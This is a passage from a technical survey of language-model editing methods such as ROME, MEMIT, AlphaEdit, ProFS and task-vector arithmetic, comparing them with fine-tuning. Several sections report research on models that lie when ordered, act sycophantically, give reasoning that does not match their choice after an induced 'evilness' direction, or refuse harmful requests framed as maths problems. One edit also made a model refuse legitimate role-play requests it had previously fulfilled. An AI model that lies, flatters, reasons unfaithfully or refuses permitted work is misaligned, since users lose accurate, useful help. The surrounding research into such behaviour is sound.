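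### MEMIT: thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, and its C gives no special protection to facts added by earlier edits. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues applied ROME edits one after another to GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, the results were good up to 10 facts and began to deteriorate at 32. Their method, MEMIT, calculates all the edits together and spreads them across several layers.

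Within one layer, MEMIT no longer requires each new fact to fit exactly. It minimises the sum of the squared errors on the old keys and on the new ones. If the columns of K₁ are the new keys and the columns of R are their residuals, the solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

C₀ is the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text, multiplied by a number λ that sets how much the old knowledge counts. A typical λ is 15,000, which weights the old knowledge as if the layer held 15,000 old keys.

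In the two-by-two example, with the same C and one new fact, this formula gives a second row of about (0.22, 0.89), which is the ROME edit shortened to 56% of its length. The output for (1, 1) rises from 1 to 2.11 instead of 3, and the shift for (1, 0) falls to 0.22. So MEMIT is less accurate on the new fact but disturbs other outputs less. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues think this explains why ROME generalises better to paraphrases when there are only a few edits.

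MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, because earlier work had found that smaller changes to the weights are more robust. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, in three steps:

1. For each fact, gradient descent finds a vector z that would make the model give the new answer if it replaced the residual stream after layer 8, at the last token of the subject. The difference between z and the actual residual stream is the gap to close.
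2. Starting at layer 3, the formula changes each layer's matrix so that its output closes a share of the remaining gap. The share is one-sixth at layer 3, one-fifth at layer 4, and so on up to the whole remainder at layer 8.
3. After each layer, MEMIT runs the model again and measures the gap afresh, because a change in one layer alters the inputs of all later layers.

If the formula worked exactly as intended at every layer, a gap of six units would shrink by one unit per layer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) describes the denominators as depositing the full residual "in equal portions". In practice, the earlier edits change the later layers' outputs, and layer 8 has to correct whatever error is left.

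After MEMIT wrote 10,000 false facts from CounterFact into GPT-J, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the original on 98.9% of the edited prompts and 88.6% of paraphrases. The score on similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, fell from 83.5% to 73.7%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in sequence, scored about 50% on all three tests. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion weights, MEMIT scored 97.2% on the edited prompts and 82.2% on paraphrases.

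Editing is quick for one fact but not for thousands. The 10,000 MEMIT edits took 7.4 hours, or about 2.7 seconds each, while fine-tuning on the same facts took around 29 minutes. Most of MEMIT's searches for z are independent, but the original code ran them one by one, so running them in parallel could narrow the difference.

### AlphaEdit: protecting chosen keys

ROME and MEMIT limit the disturbance to old keys but don't eliminate it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) argue in *AlphaEdit* that the compromise between adding new facts and preserving old ones usually favours the new facts, and that the damage adds up over many edits. They restrict the edit to changes that have no effect on a chosen set of keys.

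Let the columns of K₀ be the protected keys. The method looks for directions in the space of keys along which the protected keys have no activity. To find them, it breaks K₀K₀ᵀ down into perpendicular directions (eigenvectors), each with a number (its eigenvalue) that measures the total squared activity of the protected keys along it. It keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is practically zero, which together span the null space. From these it builds a projection matrix P, which removes every other component of a vector. Since PK₀ = 0, any change of the form ΔP satisfies

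(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

and the layer returns the same outputs for the protected keys, however large Δ is.

In the two-by-two example, suppose the engineer protects the key (1, 0). The only quiet direction is (0, 1), so the second row of the edit must have the form (0, b). Getting 3 from the key (1, 1) requires b = 2. The shift for (1, 0) is then exactly zero, and the shift for (0, 1) is 2. ROME would approach the same edit if the memory held more and more copies of (1, 0), so AlphaEdit can be seen as the limit in which protected keys count infinitely more than others. If the engineer also protected (0, 1), no quiet direction would remain, and no edit would be possible.

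For real models, Fang and colleagues take K₀ from 100,000 facts in Wikipedia. Their full objective also penalises large changes and any disturbance to K_p, the keys of facts edited in earlier rounds. Its solution is

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. This is close enough to MEMIT's formula that the change takes one line of code, and P needs computing only once for each layer.

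Eigenvalues from real data are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues count anything below 0.01 as zero, which makes the protection approximate. The proof also doesn't cover keys outside the sample. When Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiment with 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, they reproduced the published success rate of about 99%, but the score on similar subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The toy example suggests why, since the unprotected key (0.5, 1) resembles the edited key, and the edit (0, 2) shifts the outputs for both keys by 2. Suresh and Hariharan also found that the protection weakened after about 5,000 edits.

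### Exact about keys, less exact about questions

The formulas' guarantees apply to vectors inside one layer, not to the model's answers, which are what the engineer cares about. This gap is clearest when a user asks a different question about an edited subject.

ROME and MEMIT read the key at the last token of the subject's name. In a sentence that starts with "the Olympic Games", the key is the same whether the sentence goes on to mention the next host city or how often the Games take place, because the model has not yet processed those words. The edited layer therefore adds the same new value in both cases, and later layers have to determine which of the two sentences it is relevant to.

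Editing one fact about a subject often changes the model's answers about that subject's other properties. Pan, Wang and colleagues (*Precise Localization of Memories*, 2025) edited facts in GPT-J and then asked about other properties of the same subjects. On one of their two locality tests, the model gave its original answer 37.4% of the time after ROME edits and 53.2% after MEMIT edits. The CounterFact benchmark had missed this problem because its locality questions ask about the same relation for different subjects.

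Pan and colleagues propose a finer method, FiNE. It scores each neuron by how strongly the neuron pushes the model towards the old answer, then changes only the value vectors of the top-scoring neurons. FiNE kept the original answer 84.2% of the time on the same test. However, the edited model's text became more repetitive. FiNE also finds its changes by running gradient descent on those few value vectors, which makes it harder to distinguish from fine-tuning.

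These edits also work in only one direction. Changing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook", so an engineer who wants to change both has to make two edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues add that their method does not cover mathematical, spatial or procedural knowledge, which does not fit the pattern of subject, relation and object.

### From facts to conduct

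An editor takes the key for a fact from the name of its subject. Conduct is harder to edit because it has no fixed name. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements much as it is applied to facts, taking the key from the last token of the phrase that describes an action, but each edit still concerns one action. An order to lie can take any wording and concern any topic, so an editor has no single key k to look up or value v to write.

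The lying edit by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues therefore starts from the difference between the model's internal activity under orders to lie and under orders to tell the truth. For each input coordinate j of a matrix, let F_j be its average activity on the prompts that ask for a false answer and T_j its average on the prompts that ask for a true one. The contrast is

c_j = 0.27F_j − 0.73T_j

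A coordinate with activity 6 under the false instruction and 1 under the true one has a contrast of 0.89. If the activities are 2 and 1, the contrast is −0.19, so a coordinate that is only twice as active under the false instruction does not qualify. A weight's score is its size times this contrast, so a weight of 0.5 on the first coordinate scores about 0.45. The team used validation data to choose how strongly to rescale the top-scoring 4% of weights.

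This rule also has a guarantee, though a looser one than AlphaEdit's. The team gives an upper bound on how far the edit can move a layer's outputs on each kind of prompt. If every selected weight has a positive score, the bound for truthful prompts is at most 37% of the bound for false ones. The calculation assumes the layer's inputs stay fixed, but the real edit changes every layer at once. It also does not predict the words the model will produce.

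The evidence for the edit is therefore experimental. The main result is the rise in honest answers from 63.0% to 84.9% reported earlier. (Those averages match a set that includes a one-billion-weight version of OLMo 2. The main results table lists the seven-billion version instead, and its five rows average 87.2% and 62.6%.)

A comparison with placebo edits supports the claim that the contrast picks out relevant weights. The team deleted the selected weights in five models, not all of which were in the main experiment. Edits built from explicit orders to lie cut the lying rate by 13.5 points on average. Edits built the same way from truthful paraphrases changed it by 0.1 points, and random edits to weights of similar size changed it by 0.3.

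The same procedure produced the fall in sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3% mentioned earlier. The team paired 25 questions about gender with instructions to answer in a sexist way and instructions to answer fairly, built a separate edit, and tested it on 116 new items. The effect varied a lot between models, with the rate falling from 84.5% to 32.8% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72.4% to 48.3% on the small OLMo model. A system prompt asking for fairness, without the edit, lowered the rate nearly as much, to 30.2%. The edit was better than the prompt by a statistically clear margin on only one of the five models.

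The comparison included no fine-tuned model, so these results show only that an edit can have a large effect without example replies or gradients. The gain over the unedited model grew with model size in most families tested, reaching 75.5 points on Qwen2.5-32B. But simpler methods improved as well, and on OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion weights, a system prompt asking for honesty beat the edit by 9 to 17 points on the main benchmark.

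Direct editing still requires some data. Building one edit for an eight-billion-weight model took under two minutes, but to choose among five sets of prompts and six strengths, the team generated about 22,000 validation replies per model and graded them with software. The team didn't need anyone to write good replies, but it did need test questions and a way to recognise a lie.

### How precise is a 4% edit?

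In an eight-billion-weight model, 4% of the edited matrices is nearly 300 million weights. But only 0.1% to 0.8% of the weights had a positive contrast, and the near-zero weights that make up the rest of the 4% contribute almost nothing. The useful weights also vary with the prompts, since edits built from two separate groups of 25 prompts shared only about half of them. The method finds weights that work, but this is weak evidence that it has found where obedience to such orders is located.

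How precisely an edit changes behaviour matters more than how few weights it changes. The edit against lying affects only lies that someone orders. When honesty put the model at a disadvantage but nobody told it to lie, the edited Llama model was honest in 5.4% of forced choices, compared with 4.4% before. The edit also reaches beyond lying. The edit against sexist answers, built without any prompts about lying, also made Llama more honest when it was ordered to lie. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues conclude that part of what they removed is a shared mechanism for following such orders.

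The edit also reduced performance on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama. Scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as format requirements, fell by 6.2 points on average and by as much as 12.0. During selection, the team checked perplexity and honesty but not these abilities. When the team repeated the selection with a limit on the loss in MMLU accuracy, the edit still led the other training-free methods on average.

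The loss of 8 to 29 points on legitimate requests for false statements, described earlier, probably comes specifically from using prompts that framed lying as fiction. Every set of prompts that the team selected included some of these, such as "For a make-believe story, give the wrong answer". They worked better than plain orders to lie, cutting the lying rate by 22.2 points in the placebo test. The Llama edit for the main benchmark used fiction prompts alone, and Llama lost the most on legitimate requests. After the edit, it complied with 54% of role-play requests, down from 98%. When it didn't comply, it usually corrected the false statement that the user had asked for.

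The team suggests fixing this with richer reference prompts. An engineer could, for instance, add requests for harmless stories to the prompts whose responses the edit should not change. That might make the edit more selective, but the engineer would then be collecting examples of good and bad requests, as developers do for fine-tuning, and the edit would depend on how well those examples covered the cases that matter.

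## The case that the two methods differ only in degree

Direct editing borrows a good deal from training. ROME uses a gradient search to find the target value, and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still describes this kind of search as part of the standard procedure. Some researchers conclude that no real boundary separates the two methods. Both change the model's weights, and on this view the effects depend on which matrices could change, by how much, and which outputs had to stay the same, while it matters little whether the change was found with a gradient.

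*KnowledgeSmith* (2025) describes methods for editing facts and methods for making a model forget them as minimising the same kind of sum, with one term for the new behaviour, one for the behaviour to preserve and one that limits how the weights may move. LoRA fits this description because its low rank limits how the weights may move. *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) calls ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit "a unique type of fine-tuning method" because the search for the target value and the formula for the weight matrix each minimise a loss.

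### One gradient step is a rank-one edit

Take a matrix W, a key k, a desired output v and the residual r = v − Wk, as in the derivation of ROME. Let the loss be half the squared error, ½‖v − Wk‖². Its gradient with respect to W is −rkᵀ, so one step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

Δ = η r kᵀ

This is a column times a row, so the step is a rank-one edit. The new matrix maps k to Wk + η(kᵀk)r, which equals v exactly when η = 1/(kᵀk). In the earlier two-by-two example, k = (1, 1) and r = (0, 2), so the right step size is 0.5 and the second row of Δ is 0.5 × 2 × (1, 1) = (1, 1), which is the minimum-size edit. A step of 0.1 gives a row of (0.2, 0.2) and a second output of 1.4 instead of 3. Repeated steps approach the same edit, because each one adds another multiple of kᵀ to that row.

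ROME keeps the column r and multiplies the gradient by C⁻¹. With the example's C, a step size of 0.8 gives 0.8 × 2 × (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6), the ROME edit. Multiplying a gradient by a matrix is called preconditioning and is a common way to speed up training. *Moir* (2026) identifies C as one of the two parts of K-FAC, an established approximation of the curvature of the loss (how quickly the gradient changes). The other part describes gradients at the layer's output, and *Moir* proves that it drops out of the closed-form editors. Their edits therefore depend on ordinary text only through the statistics of the keys, and using a different sample of text to compute C changes the edit.

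Real training steps have the same structure. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) shows that for one token, the gradient of any weight matrix is the product of the layer's input and an error signal passed back from the output. For the second MLP matrix, the input is the key. At the output, the largest part of the error signal is the target token's vector, scaled by how far that token's probability falls short of 1. The residual stream carries this signal back to every layer, so a gradient step makes each MLP layer write more of that token's vector when the key recurs. Katz and colleagues used this to build an editing method that needs only one forward pass.

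### What many examples, layers and steps change

With several examples, the gradient is a sum of such products, one for each token, so its rank is at most the number of tokens, or ten for a ten-token prompt. A batch of conversations can easily contain more than 896 tokens, enough to reach the full rank of a matrix with 896 rows. But full rank alone does not distinguish training from editing, since MEMIT also handles thousands of keys. If the keys and target values stay fixed, gradient descent on MEMIT's squared error converges to the solution that MEMIT's formula computes in one step.

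The equivalence fails when several layers change together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, both equal to 1, and we train it to turn an input of 1 into 3. One step of size 0.1 raises both weights to 1.2. Each change alone would add 0.2 to the output, for a total of 1.4, but together they give 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. The second weight's key has also changed from 1 to 1.2, so the next gradient will be different. A formula that treats each layer as fixed leaves out these interactions, which is why MEMIT runs the model again after every layer.

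Over many steps the interactions accumulate. If an epoch is a single step on the whole dataset, the weight difference after one epoch is exactly the negative gradient times the step size. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) derives the corrections for later epochs, which grow with the square of the step size. These corrections may be small in practice. *Model Merging* (2026) reports experiments on vision models in which the first epoch's gradient dominated the size and direction of the whole training run.

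Ordinary fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps on small batches, and each step changes the gradients that follow. Halving the finished weight difference also halves the effects of these interactions. Training at half the learning rate would cut these effects to about a quarter, according to the analysis in *Task Vector Descent* (2026). The path of training therefore affects the final weights, and the single-step algebra omits this effect.

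### Shared faults and shared remedies

If direct editing is a form of training, it should have training's faults and respond to the same remedies. Gupta and colleagues found that it overfits. Llama 3 8B gave an average probability of 49% to facts from its pre-training and 99% to facts written in by a batch version of ROME. The team then tried early stopping, a remedy from ordinary training. They ended the search for the target value as soon as the new answer was the most probable one on every prompt in the search. The average probability of the edited facts fell to 61%. With early stopping, success after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits to the same model rose from 72.7% to 88.4% on the edited facts and from 63.4% to 82.1% on paraphrases.

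*CrispEdit* (2026) applies the same reasoning to AlphaEdit's constraint on protected keys. Many changes to a layer's outputs barely affect the loss, so *CrispEdit* allows any change along directions where the loss has little curvature. It proves that AlphaEdit allows only a strict subset of these changes, and attributes AlphaEdit's worse trade-off between successful edits and preserved abilities to this extra restriction.

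### MEND: a learned rule for altering gradients

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) starts from the ordinary fine-tuning gradient for one correction, such as a new answer to "Who is the prime minister of the UK?". For each token, that gradient is the product of two vectors, an error signal δ and an input u. The paper's method, MEND, uses a small auxiliary network to alter both vectors. The product of the altered vectors, scaled by a learned step size, is the edit. Working with vectors keeps the auxiliary network small, because for a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix it takes 20,000 numbers as input instead of 100 million.

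MEND's auxiliary network is trained on many sample edits. One part of its loss measures whether the edited model gives the new answer to a rephrased question, and the other measures how much the model's predictions change on a randomly drawn input. When training begins, the network returns both of its input vectors essentially unchanged, so MEND starts out as a plain gradient step and departs from it gradually, which makes it hard to say when it stops being fine-tuning.

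On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 88% of edits and raised perplexity by 0.031, while fine-tuning the same matrices succeeded on 80% and raised perplexity by 0.125. Adding a penalty for changed predictions cut fine-tuning's success rate to 36% without reducing the rise in perplexity much. On an 11-billion-weight question-answering model, MEND led fine-tuning by only two points. These results support the view that constraints matter more than gradients, since both methods used the same gradient and MEND's learned rule made better use of it. However, the rule's quality depends on its training data, and randomly drawn inputs rarely test similar subjects, on which MEND did badly in CounterFact.

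### ProFS: an edit as a cleaner training step

Another argument for the position begins with an edit that uses no gradient at all. Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, introduced ProFS (Projection Filter for Subspaces) to make models write less toxic text. It needs pairs of toxic and non-toxic passages, and treats each of the model's upper layers in three steps:

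1. Run every passage through the model, record one vector for each, and subtract the non-toxic vector from the toxic one in each pair. Then remove from each difference its component along the average non-toxic vector, which mainly encodes punctuation and common words.
2. Find the few perpendicular directions that account for most of what remains. The team used two for GPT-2 Medium and ten for larger models.
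3. Replace the second MLP matrix W with (I − P)W, where P is the projection onto those directions. The layer can then no longer write anything along them.

In two dimensions, if the toxic direction is (0, 1), the edit sets the second row of W to zero and leaves the first row unchanged.

The team compared ProFS with DPO on GPT-2 Medium, using prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. The unedited model's toxicity score was 48.0%.

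| Data | Toxicity after DPO | Toxicity after ProFS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 pairs | 47.4% | 30.6% |
| 500 pairs | 37.6% | 26.8% |
| 500 pairs, a fifth of the labels swapped | 44.6% | 26.7% |
| 500 pairs, half of the labels swapped | 51.4% | 28.2% |

With 500 pairs, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. The edit harmed the model's predictions of ordinary text somewhat more, raising perplexity from 29.7 to 32.5, while DPO left it at 29.8. On a broader set of preferences, a judge model preferred the answers of Mistral 7B edited with ProFS to the original model's 78.2% of the time, compared with 74.1% for DPO. The comparison may slightly favor ProFS, because the team tuned the number of directions by cross-validation but ran DPO with default settings from earlier work.

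Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS amounts to a single DPO step with the noise taken out. They consider a simplified model in which the probability of the next token y is proportional to exp(w_yᵀWx), where x is the vector for the text so far and w_y is the vector for the token. Each pair then contributes to the first DPO gradient in proportion to

w₊x₊ᵀ − w₋x₋ᵀ

where the signs mark the two members of the pair. They also assume that a toxic passage's vector is the sum of a common-word part, a topic part that it shares with its partner, a toxic part and noise. The DPO gradient contains the toxic part mixed up with the others, and needs many pairs to average out the noise. ProFS cancels the shared parts by subtraction and extracts the toxic directions from what is left, so it needs fewer pairs. As a check, the team computed real first-step DPO gradients for GPT-2. These overlapped with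 the toxic directions much more than random matrices did, and the overlap grew with the number of pairs.

This is good evidence that the two methods use the same information, but it doesn't show that they are the same operation. The derivation covers one linear layer, one token and one step, while the DPO runs in the table took many steps through a whole network. The two methods also respond differently to swapped labels. Swapping a pair's labels turns its difference vector t into −t, but ProFS depends only on ttᵀ, which is the same for both. The edit resists label noise because it hardly uses the labels. It removes the axis along which the passages differ, whichever end the developer prefers, whereas a DPO step pushes the model towards the end labelled as preferred.

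Researchers have since applied training-free edits to other traits, including lying in the 2026 edit. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, links sycophancy to the dominant directions of a single MLP matrix in ten of eleven open models. Shrinking the dominant direction made the affected models less sycophantic, and amplifying it made them more so. Unlike ProFS, this edit therefore has an adjustable strength.

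### Subtracting one fine-tune from another

The weight difference produced by training can itself be used to edit a model. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) defines a task vector τ as a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before. Adding λτ to the original weights reproduces the fine-tuned model when λ = 1 and moves the weights in the opposite direction when λ is negative.

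Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised its share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the resulting weight change, called a task vector, from the original model lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. The strength of the subtraction was chosen on held-out data. A random vector of the same size had no effect. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments reduced toxic outputs less, to 1.8%, and raised perplexity more, to 17.2.

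Another control in that experiment shows that the one-step algebra does not extend to a full training run. For a single step, subtracting the task vector is identical to gradient ascent, which moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on toxic text. Over a full run, gradient ascent eliminated toxic outputs but also pushed perplexity above ten billion, which made the model useless. The loss on unwanted text has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it until the model is ruined. A task vector, by contrast, comes from a fine-tuned model that still writes normally.

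Arithmetic on weights has no obvious reason to work in a non-linear network. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) attributes its success to weight disentanglement, meaning that different task vectors affect the model on different inputs. Fine-tuning a linear approximation of the model strengthened this property and made the arithmetic work better.

Fierro and Roger (2026), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, use two fine-tunes instead of one. They have a model answer simple questions twice, first with a system prompt to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then with one to show its opposite. They train one LoRA copy of the model on each set of answers, without the prompts. Subtracting one copy's weights from the other's gives a direction for the trait, which they add to a model or subtract from it. Much of what both copies learned,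 such as the answer format, should cancel out, much as the shared topic does in ProFS.

Fierro and Roger tested weight arithmetic for sycophancy on questions further from the training data than those in earlier studies of activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions, and weight arithmetic did better, especially at changing the substance of an answer and not just its tone. They also fine-tuned a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then tested it on problems where the suggestion was always wrong. Subtracting the sycophancy direction partly undid the model's tendency to agree while keeping its improvement at the task.

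In one experiment, researchers added a direction for "evilness" to induce misalignment and gave the model multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. When the model answered directly, the effect of weight arithmetic carried over better than that of activation steering. When the model reasoned first, activation steering more often produced reasoning that didn't match the final choice, though the results depended a lot on the question format.

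A further experiment compared weight arithmetic with activation steering and ordinary training. Fierro and Roger took models that had learned never to refuse school mathematics problems and tested whether they would refuse harmful requests phrased as such problems. Weight arithmetic restored refusals, but activation steering on the same data did not. Mixing the refusal examples into the training data also generalised surprisingly far. Fierro and Roger tried few other baselines and measured side effects only with narrow multiple-choice tests. *CreativityNeuro* later applied contrastive weight steering to creative tasks without any training data, and reports gains of up to 14 human percentile points on a vocabulary test of creativity.

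Some advocates extend the position to activation steering. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat a steering vector as a kind of weight update, because it changes a layer's bias, the constant the layer adds to its output. They varied the strength of fine-tuned weights, LoRA updates and steering vectors on two models and got curves of similar shape. The target trait first grew in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while coherence was best near zero strength and declined on either side.

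Fierro and Roger's comparisons show that the methods are not interchangeable, even when their curves are similar. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*. They show that small weight changes and small activation changes have closely related effects, and their trained form of steering came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average. But they also prove that weight changes and steering can express different functions. Changing the second MLP matrix alters only what the MLP layer adds to the residual stream, while steering after the layer acts on the sum of that contribution and the rest of the stream, and cannot adjust one without the other.

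### Differences that survive the algebra

The most useful remaining difference is how much an engineer can know about a change before making it. With ROME, the engineer knows the matrix, the rank and the row of the edit before choosing the new fact, because the row depends only on the subject's key and C. With ProFS, the engineer can list the words closest to each direction that the edit would remove. In GPT-2, the first two directions matched obscenities and the third matched words such as "disclaimer" and "Opinion", so a rank-two edit would remove the first two and keep the third. With LoRA fine-tuning, the engineer knows which matrices will change and the maximum rank of the change, but has to run the training to find out its direction.

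This difference doesn't match the division between gradient-based and formula-based methods. MEND computes its edit in one pass, but a trained network determines the result, so the engineer can't predict it any better than the result of fine-tuning. In weight arithmetic, the engineer chooses the sign and strength of a direction that two training runs produced. Even ROME's column comes from a gradient search. An engineer who can predict how the weights will change also can't necessarily predict how the model will behave. Mitchell and colleagues cite earlier evidence that limiting how far the weights move doesn't always limit how much the model's behaviour changes. If constraints are what matter, then the most important ones are those on the model's outputs.

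Unlike editing by formula, training also measures the whole network's loss after each step, so later steps can correct errors caused by interactions between layers. Engineers can often strengthen the effect by training longer, but applying the same ProFS projection twice has the same effect as applying it once, and doubling the data from 500 pairs to 1,000 lowered toxicity by only 0.2 points.

Finally, a formula requires a correct hypothesis about the model. ProFS assumes that common words account for the average vector. When Uppaal and colleagues skipped the step that protects this vector, toxicity fell to 9.9%, but perplexity rose to 94.9 and the text became nonsense. ProFS also depends on the right choice of layers. Editing layers 1 to 10 of GPT-2 Medium instead of the upper layers raised toxicity from 48.0% to 74.6%.

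## Does it matter which weights are changed?

An engineer who edits weights by formula must first choose which weights to change. ROME changes one matrix in one layer, and applying ProFS to the wrong layers makes GPT-2 more toxic. Fine-tuning can update every weight. Critics therefore object that direct editing requires behaviours to be located in a particular part of the network, and that many may not be. Much of the dispute comes from confusing where a model stores the information behind an answer with where a change to the weights can alter that answer.

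### Causal tracing

The main evidence that facts have a location came from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues used in 2022 to decide where ROME should write. They damaged the model's input and then looked for internal activity that was enough to repair the answer. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the procedure is:

1. Run the model normally, record its activity at every token and layer, and note the probability p of "Seattle".
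2. Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" and run the model again. It can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and the probability falls to p*.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but at one token and one layer put back the activity from the normal run. Let the rest of the computation proceed, and note the new probability p′.

The total effect of the noise is p − p*, and the indirect effect of the restored activity is p′ − p*. Repeating step 3 at every token and layer shows which activity matters.

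Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. The team then repeated the residual stream test with the MLP outputs at that token frozen in their noisy state. Restoring the lowest layers now recovered almost nothing, while restoring higher layers still worked, so recovery from the lowest layers depended on the MLP layers in between.

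Meng and colleagues concluded that middle MLP layers retrieve facts about a subject as the model processes the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the sentence. They conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well, which is less specific about layers than later summaries imply.

### Where edits succeed

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact whether tracing a fact to a layer shows where to edit it. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers, one layer at a time. The tracing score was the share of the lost probability that restoration brought back. In one trace, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, so a restoration that raised it to 0.462 would score 0.5.

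Tracing located many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Yet ROME edits at layer 6 achieved 99% of the possible rise in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other tested layer except the last achieved more than 96%. Edits at layer 6 worked slightly less well on facts with strong traces there (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers trace strength was unrelated to edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing score raised this to 94.8%.

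Those last two figures are weaker evidence against tracing than they seem. ROME worked at almost every layer except the last, so that one layer probably accounts for most of the variance, leaving little for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also ran a harder and more convincing set of tests, in which they tried to erase facts, strengthen them and change them in other ways, using ROME, MEMIT and fine-tuning confined to either one layer or five. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing scores added at most 3.2 percentage points.

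Editing a layer where tracing did not find the fact may work because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. Suppose layers 5 and 16 each add 3 units in favour of "Seattle". Tracing would find both. An engineer can still edit layer 10 to add 10 units in favour of "Paris", and the model will answer "Paris" even though the other two layers still add 6 units for "Seattle". Hase and colleagues hypothesise that "[m]any layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this puzzling because later layers depend on getting the right input from earlier ones.

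They don't conclude that tracing is useless. It pointed to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average than at other tokens. But tracing shows where a running model carries information, which is different from showing where to intervene.

Later evidence mostly supports this. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) reports that follow-up work on more models confirmed that the choice of layer to edit predicts an edit's success better than tracing does. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) adds that tracing results are unstable, since three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location traced to layers 16, 12 and 20.

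### A hundred and sixty places to put a fact

Yang and colleagues asked the same question about training. In each of the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, they picked five targets: the whole layer, its attention matrices, its whole MLP, and two of the MLP's matrices separately. They fine-tuned each of these 160 targets on its own with the same 1,000 facts, and ran similar sweeps on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Nearly every target gave near-perfect success, including the attention matrices, which ROME and MEMIT do not change. Results on the other tests were worse.

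| Test | Best layers | Best part of the layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on the trained question | Almost any | Almost any; the MLP's output matrix was steadiest |
| Rewordings of the question | About 3–8, with a smaller peak at 20–25 | The whole layer or the whole MLP |
| Retained general ability | Later layers, with another peak early on | A single MLP matrix |

No location scored best on every measure. The team prioritized general ability, since a developer can improve performance on rewordings by adding paraphrases to the training data. They chose the MLP's output matrix in layer 22 for Llama, the same matrix in layer 6 for Qwen, and all of layer 23 for Mistral. In larger models too, success barely depended on the location. In Qwen2.5-72B, which has 80 layers, training the MLP's output matrix in either layer 6 or layer 19 worked on at least 98.6% of the facts.

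The early peak for rewordings roughly matches the layers that MEMIT edits in GPT-J. Tracing averaged over many facts may therefore have helped researchers find a good region to edit, even though a single fact's trace is a poor guide to where to edit that fact. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives this idea mixed support, based on tests of two diffusion language models, which fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, average tracing scores and edit success rose and fell together across layers, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working well beyond the layers with strong traces.

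The sweep also suggests that fine-tuning works best on a small, chosen set of weights, at least for implanting facts. Yang and colleagues tried training all the weights, or several layers at once, and dropped both options because they performed poorly and damaged general abilities.

Changing even fewer weights can reduce side effects without making edits less successful. In the comparison by Pan and colleagues, the neuron-level method FiNE disturbed far fewer unrelated answers than ROME and MEMIT, and all three methods succeeded on more than 99% of edits to GPT-J. FiNE also computes its changes differently, so the choice of weights may not fully explain the reduction in side effects.

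### Truthfulness at random attention heads

Facts may be unusual, so it is useful to run the same test on a behaviour such as truthfulness. Alpaca-7B has 1,024 attention heads, the parallel units that make up its attention layers. Earlier researchers had trained a simple classifier on each head's activity to tell true answers from false ones. They then made the model more truthful by adding a vector at the 16 heads where the classifier did best. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) repeated this and found that adding vectors at those heads worked far better than adding them at random heads. Most researchers would take that as evidence that truthfulness is localized in those heads.

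Wang and Veitch then replaced the simple vector with the best change that training could find, a rank-one LoRA update restricted to the chosen heads and trained on pairs of true and false answers. Training 16 random heads often worked as well as training the selected 16, and about as well as training all the heads. They also tried 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these heads were each enough on their own, and the classifier had not done well on any of the five.

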